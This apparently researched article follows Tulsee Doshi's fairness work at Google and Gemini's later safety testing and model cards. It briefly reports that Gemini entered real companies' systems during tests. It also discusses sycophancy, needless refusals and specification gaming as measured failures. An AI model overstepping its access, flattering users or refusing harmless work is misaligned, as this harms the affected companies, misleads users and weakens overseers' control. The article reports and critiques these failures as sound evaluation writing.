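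The team had first tried adversarial training, which, unlike the correlation penalty, needs an extra component. This component learns to predict group membership from the main model's internal features, while training adjusts the main model to make those predictions fail. The two keep changing in response to each other, and Beutel and colleagues found the process sometimes unstable and hard to run reliably.

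These are the ratios of false positive rates at each stage, averaged over ten training runs, where 1 means equal treatment:

| Version of the model | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear model | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Small neural network | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Network with adversarial training for Group 1 | 1.04 | not given |
| Network with correlation penalty for Group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Network with penalties for both groups | not given | 1.11 |

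The starting ratios are lower than the 5.3 and 2.18 given earlier, probably because they take difficulty into account, though the paper does not say so explicitly. It would be wrong to present the result as a fall from 5.3 to 1.05. Group 2's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the paper gives 1.37, not 1.25, as the starting point for 1.31.

Much of the improvement came from replacing a very simple model with a better one, before the team added any fairness method. For Group 1, the penalty then closed most of the remaining gap and did about as well as adversarial training. Protecting Group 1 barely helped Group 2, so a team can't assume that a remedy for one group will help another.

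Group 2's result is less encouraging than its ratio. Adding the second penalty did not lower the group's own false positive rate, so if the ratio became more equal, the rate for everyone else must have risen. Beutel and colleagues name better accuracy for such groups as an important next step.

The plots omit absolute values because Google considered the measurements sensitive, so readers can't tell whether the model wrongly flagged one harmless item in ten or one in a hundred thousand. The same ratio would mean very different amounts of harm in those two cases. The paper also covers only items already in the system, so people whom earlier mistakes had driven away would not appear in the data. Doshi raised the same problem about people who can't get a product at all.

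### A stronger penalty

A correlation of zero does not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose every harmless item from group A gets a score of 0.5, while half of group B's get 0.1 and half get 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so the correlation is zero. With a threshold of 0.8, the model flags none of group A's harmless items and half of group B's.

Some of the same researchers, without Doshi, soon addressed this in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019). The paper introduced MinDiff, a family of penalties that includes the original one. The new version compares the two groups' full distributions of scores instead of only their averages.

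They tested both versions on census records of over 40,000 people, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The correlation penalty cut the difference in false positive rates between men and women from 14 percentage points to 2, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. A team can't judge a model by its fairness metric alone, because a model that answered "no" for everyone would produce no false positives and therefore no gap. The new penalty brought the gap below 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%.

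In a large Google production system, the ratio of false positive rates was 5.22 with the correlation penalty and 2.82 with the new penalty, and neither hurt performance on the main task. This was a big improvement, but the model still wrongly flagged the protected group almost three times as often. Researchers have kept using the approach. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), for example, includes MinDiff among its fair-training methods.

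Doshi also helped adapt the correlation penalty to recommendation systems, where the harm is a low ranking. This version uses pairs of items of which the user clicked only one, and measures how often the model had ranked the clicked item higher. If this happens less often when the clicked item comes from a certain group, the system is underrating that group's items. Prost and colleagues report that the correlation penalty reduced this gap between groups by 60% in a production system, and that their own penalty reduced the remaining gap by 65%.

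### Fairness Indicators

Few teams outside Google could build all this themselves. *Build more inclusive TensorFlow pipelines with fairness indicators* (Doshi and Greer, October 2019) announced Fairness Indicators, a free tool for the measuring part. It calculates false positive rates, false negative rates and similar metrics for each group, and compares them with a baseline at several thresholds. It also gives confidence intervals, which help a team tell a real difference from chance when a group has few examples.

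The test data must record which group each example belongs to. If it doesn't, TensorFlow's guide *Fairness Indicators* suggests finding another test set or using a related feature as a stand-in. Xu and Doshi (2019) cautioned in *Fairness Indicators* that good results for every group do not necessarily prove that a system is fair.

Google was still updating the measuring tool in late April 2025, according to the software index ecosyste.ms. The index lists TensorFlow's companion library for reducing the gaps as archived.

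### When the model lacks the answer

Some errors remain however well a team trains its model. Turkish uses the pronoun "o" for "he", "she" and "it", and Google Translate used to turn it into "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. It had learned from hundreds of millions of existing translations, which reflect old assumptions about who does which job. More balanced data could weaken the stereotype, but no amount of data would settle Doshi's example of translating "Casey is my friend" into Spanish. Translate has to choose between "amigo" and "amiga", and the sentence doesn't give Casey's gender.

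The person asking for the translation may well know which word is right, so Google decided to show both and let them choose. When Doshi spoke in May 2019, the feature covered only single words in a few languages. She mentioned that Casey might be non-binary, which the two options still don't cover.

Offering a choice also required better modelling. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, explains that the first system produced the masculine and feminine translations separately. The two often differed in more than gender, and the system failed to show both for up to 40% of the queries that should have had them. Google's replacement translates once, checks whether the result has added a gender that the original lacks and, if so, rewrites the sentence with the other gender. It then checks that nothing else has changed. For Turkish to English, the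 new method reduced unsupported gender choices by 95%, compared with 60% for the old one.

Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence, lacks the same information. If someone writes that they are meeting an investor next week, nothing in the sentence indicates whether "him" or "her" should follow. Google therefore dropped suggestions with gendered pronouns. Smart Compose can leave the writer to type a few more letters, but Translate can't leave a blank where the user has asked for a word.

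## What became of these ideas when she took charge of Gemini?

Perspective did one job, so Jigsaw could define a mistake and count the mistakes for each group. Gemini answers questions, writes software and carries out tasks, and Google uses the same model in Search, the Gemini app and tools for outside developers, so nobody can list in advance all the mistakes it might make.

In two interviews in May 2026, Doshi described how Google tests such a model. One was with Fast Company Middle East, and the other was for the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *The Model Eats the Scaffolding* (2026), where she appeared with Logan Kilpatrick, a colleague at Google DeepMind. The podcast's software-generated transcript spells Doshi's first name several ways and attributes some of host Nathan Labenz's questions to Kilpatrick, so its wording may be slightly off.

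Google DeepMind has changed leaders since then. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced on 5 August that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory and oversee Gemini's development.

### Testing every checkpoint

Doshi told Labenz that her colleagues run "pretty extensive safety evaluations" on every checkpoint, a version of a model saved during development. They look for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), problems in role play, and loops in which the model repeats itself or goes deeper and deeper into one line of thought. They compare the results "launch over launch". She said this matters more as people start to use Gemini for hours a day.

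Testing every checkpoint follows the advice Doshi gave developers in her 2019 talk with Pan, to "test early and test often". But the tests she listed in 2026 concern how the model treats any user, while her earlier work compared how models treated different groups.

Gemini 3 got middling results on Spiral-Bench, an outside test of sycophancy, according to the Substack newsletter thezvi. In the test, one language model judges how far another flatters users or reinforces their delusions. Gemini 3 still did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had reached the maximum score for sycophancy. Keough (2026) argues in *The Granularity Gap* that pass-or-fail tests hide such differences of degree. The paper's audit scored 8,830 responses from eight versions of Gemini on five-point scales, separately for sycophancy and truthfulness.

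Google's own incentives may push Gemini toward flattery. Doshi told Fast Company Middle East that Gemini's persona will evolve as Google sees what users "resonate with and don't resonate with". Many people like flattery, so a team that follows their reactions needs a separate test to detect when the model starts telling users what they want to hear.

### How failures get back to the model

Doshi also described a feedback loop. The Gemini team trains a model and gives it to many product teams to build with. When the model fails, a product team first tries rewording the prompt, the instructions that the product gives the model. If that doesn't work, the team finds out where the model goes wrong and tells the Gemini team, which turns the failure into new tests and training data for the next version.

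When Doshi worked in Responsible AI, a team whose speech feature misheard one accent would have sought help with its own model. Now it can report the problem to the Gemini team, and a fix would reach every other product that uses Gemini to understand speech, though a flaw in Gemini also affects all those products.

The loop also depends on someone noticing the failure. Kilpatrick asked listeners to press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button when Gemini goes wrong. In 2019, Doshi had warned that some users are less likely than others to send feedback, and recommended user research and several ways of reaching different communities.

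Outsiders can't easily check whose experience gets into the training data. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores Google zero on disclosing which of its products supply the most user data for building its models.

Speed is another constraint, because any safety check that runs before the user sees an answer adds to the wait. Doshi said that when a new model is slower, live experiments in Search and the Gemini app show the harm even if its answers are "hugely better". She gave this as a reason to invest in Flash and Flash-Lite, Google's faster and cheaper models. Cheaper models also address her earlier concern about people who can't get a product at all. She told Fast Company Middle East that she judges Google's AI spending partly by what it could do for people like her mother.

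### The question about distress

Labenz mentioned reports of Gemini sounding discouraged and getting stuck in a "doom loop", and asked whether Doshi wanted to see less "psychological distress" in each new generation. She said she hadn't thought about that phrase. She then talked about how Gemini communicates with its users and brought up the checkpoint tests.

Kilpatrick called such episodes a "model bug". When Labenz asked about interviewing models on how they feel about their deployment, Kilpatrick said a model has no information about its deployment and is "just pontificating".

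Doshi's tests could detect a despairing loop whatever its cause. Passing them would show that the model had stopped producing that kind of text, but not whether it had ever been in distress. In her answer, Doshi rightly treats the loop as a problem for the user and takes no position on the model's welfare.

### Refusing, answering and going too far

Doshi told Fast Company Middle East that there is "always a trade-off" between not responding, giving a nuanced answer, and giving one that goes too far. This trade-off would arise, for example, if a user wrote that they felt fine and asked whether they could stop taking their blood-pressure tablets.

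If Gemini refuses to discuss medicine, it gives no bad advice, but the user learns nothing and may stop taking their blood pressure tablets. A nuanced answer would explain that high blood pressure often has no symptoms, that feeling fine may mean the tablets are working, and that stopping some of these drugs suddenly is dangerous. It would suggest asking the doctor whether a lower dose is possible. Gemini would go too far if it wrote a timetable for coming off the tablets without knowing which drug they contain, or if it sycophantically agreed that someone who feels fine must be cured.

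A team needs to measure bad answers and needless refusals together, because a model that refused every medical question would never break a rule on medical advice, and one that answered everything would never refuse needlessly. Gemini's image generator had both problems in 2024, when it produced inaccurate historical pictures and refused harmless requests. Doshi said her team is still trying to find the balance, and she gave no figure for how many needless refusals would be acceptable to prevent a given number of bad answers.

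### Agents and trust

The interviewer at Fast Company Middle East said it was reassuring when an agent, an AI system that takes actions to complete tasks, declined to answer a question. Doshi replied that agents need a different persona from chatbots. Agents have to help users clarify what they want, and Google has to put guardrails on what the agents do.

Doshi gave an example from her own work. When Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, asked her for an update on the figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash, she had Spark, Gemini's personal agent, collect the numbers from several places and build a slide deck. She checked every number by hand before the deck went to Hassabis, and all of them were correct. "You do that a few times," she said, and "then you start building trust".

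Checking everything at first is sensible, but a few good results are weak evidence of reliability. If one deck in twenty contained a wrong number, three decks in a row would still be correct 86% of the time. Doshi also knew where to look up the right figures. Someone who asks an agent to compare pension plans may be unable to check the answer, and would then need to trust the agent more than she did.

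Checking afterwards works for slides because a wrong number does no harm until somebody sends the deck, but an agent with access to other systems can do damage before anyone reviews its work. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google has since confirmed that Gemini entered real companies' systems during tests. Tests for flattery and repetitive loops wouldn't reveal that kind of behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October on a later model, does assess "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", which covers models that complete a task in a way nobody wanted or go beyond what they should do.

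### Using Gemini to improve Gemini

Labenz asked whether Google had dates for handing AI research over to AI. Doshi gave none, but said her colleagues already use Gemini to improve Gemini, for anything from routine productivity to running evaluations and suggesting research ideas. She said Google wants to go further.

Doshi said the lead for safety and alignment ("Anka" in the transcript, evidently Anca Dragan) had messaged her from a hot tub to say that Gemini could now run ablations from a phone. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one ingredient of a model, such as part of its training data, to see what difference it makes. Dragan had started a batch to investigate safety issues and had a report within the hour.

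Doshi thought this leaves people more time to interpret results and decide what to do next. Kilpatrick was more cautious and expected humans to stay in control for now, because a mistake in a large training run costs so much.

Faster ablations could let a safety team test many more possible causes of a problem before launch. But if Gemini runs the experiments on Gemini and also writes the report, a blind spot in the model could affect both. Doshi says she checked her slides by hand, but she doesn't mention anyone checking Dragan's report.

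The October report on Gemini 4 Argon found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Both findings fit Doshi's story, since cutting an experiment from a week to an hour speeds up the whole project only if the experiment was holding it up.

### The missing model card

In the 2019 talk, Doshi promoted model cards, public documents that describe a model's intended uses, training, test results and limits. She wanted the cards to have a consistent format, whether a model judged comments or detected faces. Her sample card gave separate results for children, adults and older people. She said the framework was "not about achieving perfection", so a developer could publish a card for a model that still had faults.

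Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in late March 2025, when Doshi was head of product for the Gemini models. The company promoted it as its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the missing card as an apparent breach of several promises. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports for all major public releases that went beyond the state of the art. The reports were to cover safety tests, limitations and "societal risks such as fairness and bias". Google made similar commitments under a G7 code that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

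Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was coming. It also treated the model as unfinished, labelling the March release "Experimental" and only later calling the model a preview. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* still lists no card for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, "was released as an experimental model only".

This has some merit, since an early release brings in the feedback that Doshi's loop needs, and a card for a model that will change in weeks soon goes out of date. But a label doesn't limit who can misuse a model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google was making this one widely available to American college students. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market first and look into its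 safety later. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic thought their own models were close to being able to help make biological weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models, and the public couldn't tell whether it was also more dangerous. Transformer added that OpenAI had been late with a report too.

Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. The card had benchmark scores and a short table of safety results, but no results on dangerous capabilities. It listed the model's main safety limitations as refusing harmless requests and sounding "preachy" when it refused. Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, called the card "meager" and suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had decided to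 hold back the results until the full release. Google denied that it had broken its commitments.

Google published the results on dangerous capabilities on 9 May, in an update to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It reported that the model had not reached any level at which it would pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra protection, but had crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google explained that tests on Gemini 2.0 had already made the company confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach the dangerous levels. That suggests Google relied partly on the older model's results, though it doesn't settle which of Bankston's explanations was right.

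The two versions of the card also disagree about the same model. Both compare the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Change since Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentage points | April card | May card |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of safety rules in text | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Breaches across several languages | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Breaches when the user sends an image | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
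| Following instructions safely | +12.6 | +4.3 |

Google had improved its tests in between and warned readers not to compare the results with earlier cards. That reasonably explains the differences. Still, the measured improvement with images shrank by four-fifths while the model stayed the same, so a difference of a few points between launches may come as much from the test as from Gemini.

Google's timing has since improved. As thezvi noted, it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a card and safety results. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised more information than in earlier cards. The Gemini 4 Argon card and Google's safety announcement for the model, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), are both dated 13 October 2026. A separate safety report on Argon is more than 90 pages long and has sections on weapons, cyberattacks,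 manipulation and loss of control.

### A 2026 card beside the 2019 plan

Gemini 3.5 Flash is the model Doshi was launching when she gave the two interviews. This is how Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) compares with what she described in 2019:

| What Doshi described in 2019 | Gemini 3.5 Flash card |
|---|---|
| Intended uses | Agents, coding and long business processes |
| Training data | Refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card |
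| Limitations | Refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card |
| Test results | Benchmarks, and changes in safety scores since Gemini 3 Flash |
| Results by group | None |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, for a model released later in the summer, refers readers to the 3.6 card for the model's safety policies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card refers them to the 3.5 card, which refers them to the card for Gemini 3. This saves Google from repeating itself, but a reader has to open four documents to learn what rules the newest of these models should follow.

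The 3.5 card supports part of Doshi's account of testing. It reports that, compared with the previous model, breaches of the text safety rules fell by 3.9 points and the tone of refusals improved. Specialists outside the development team also tried to make the model misbehave, and the model met Google's child safety thresholds for launch. But the card has no scores for sycophancy, role play or loops, so readers have to take Doshi's word for those tests.

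Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't guarantee progress either. Gemini 3.7 Flash broke the text safety rules 1.17 percentage points more often than 3.6, and Google released it, describing the two as similar. The change is small and may be noise, but it's hard to judge without the underlying rates. An increase from 1% to 2.17% would more than double the breaches, while one from 20% to 21.17% would raise them by about 6%.

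The lack of results by group is the largest departure from the 2019 plan. A general model's results are harder to break down by group than a comment filter's, because most requests don't reveal who is asking and many have no single right answer. The closest result in the 3.5 card is a safety score covering several languages, which Google reports as one figure for all of them.

Yet some of Doshi's earlier methods would carry over directly. Gemini accepts speech and images, so Google could report its errors by accent or skin tone. The card also has a score for unjustified refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request. This score is a false positive rate, the measure Doshi and her co-authors compared between groups in 2019. Google could ask Gemini the same harmless question about gay, Muslim and Christian parents, count the refusals for each, and print the three numbers in the card.
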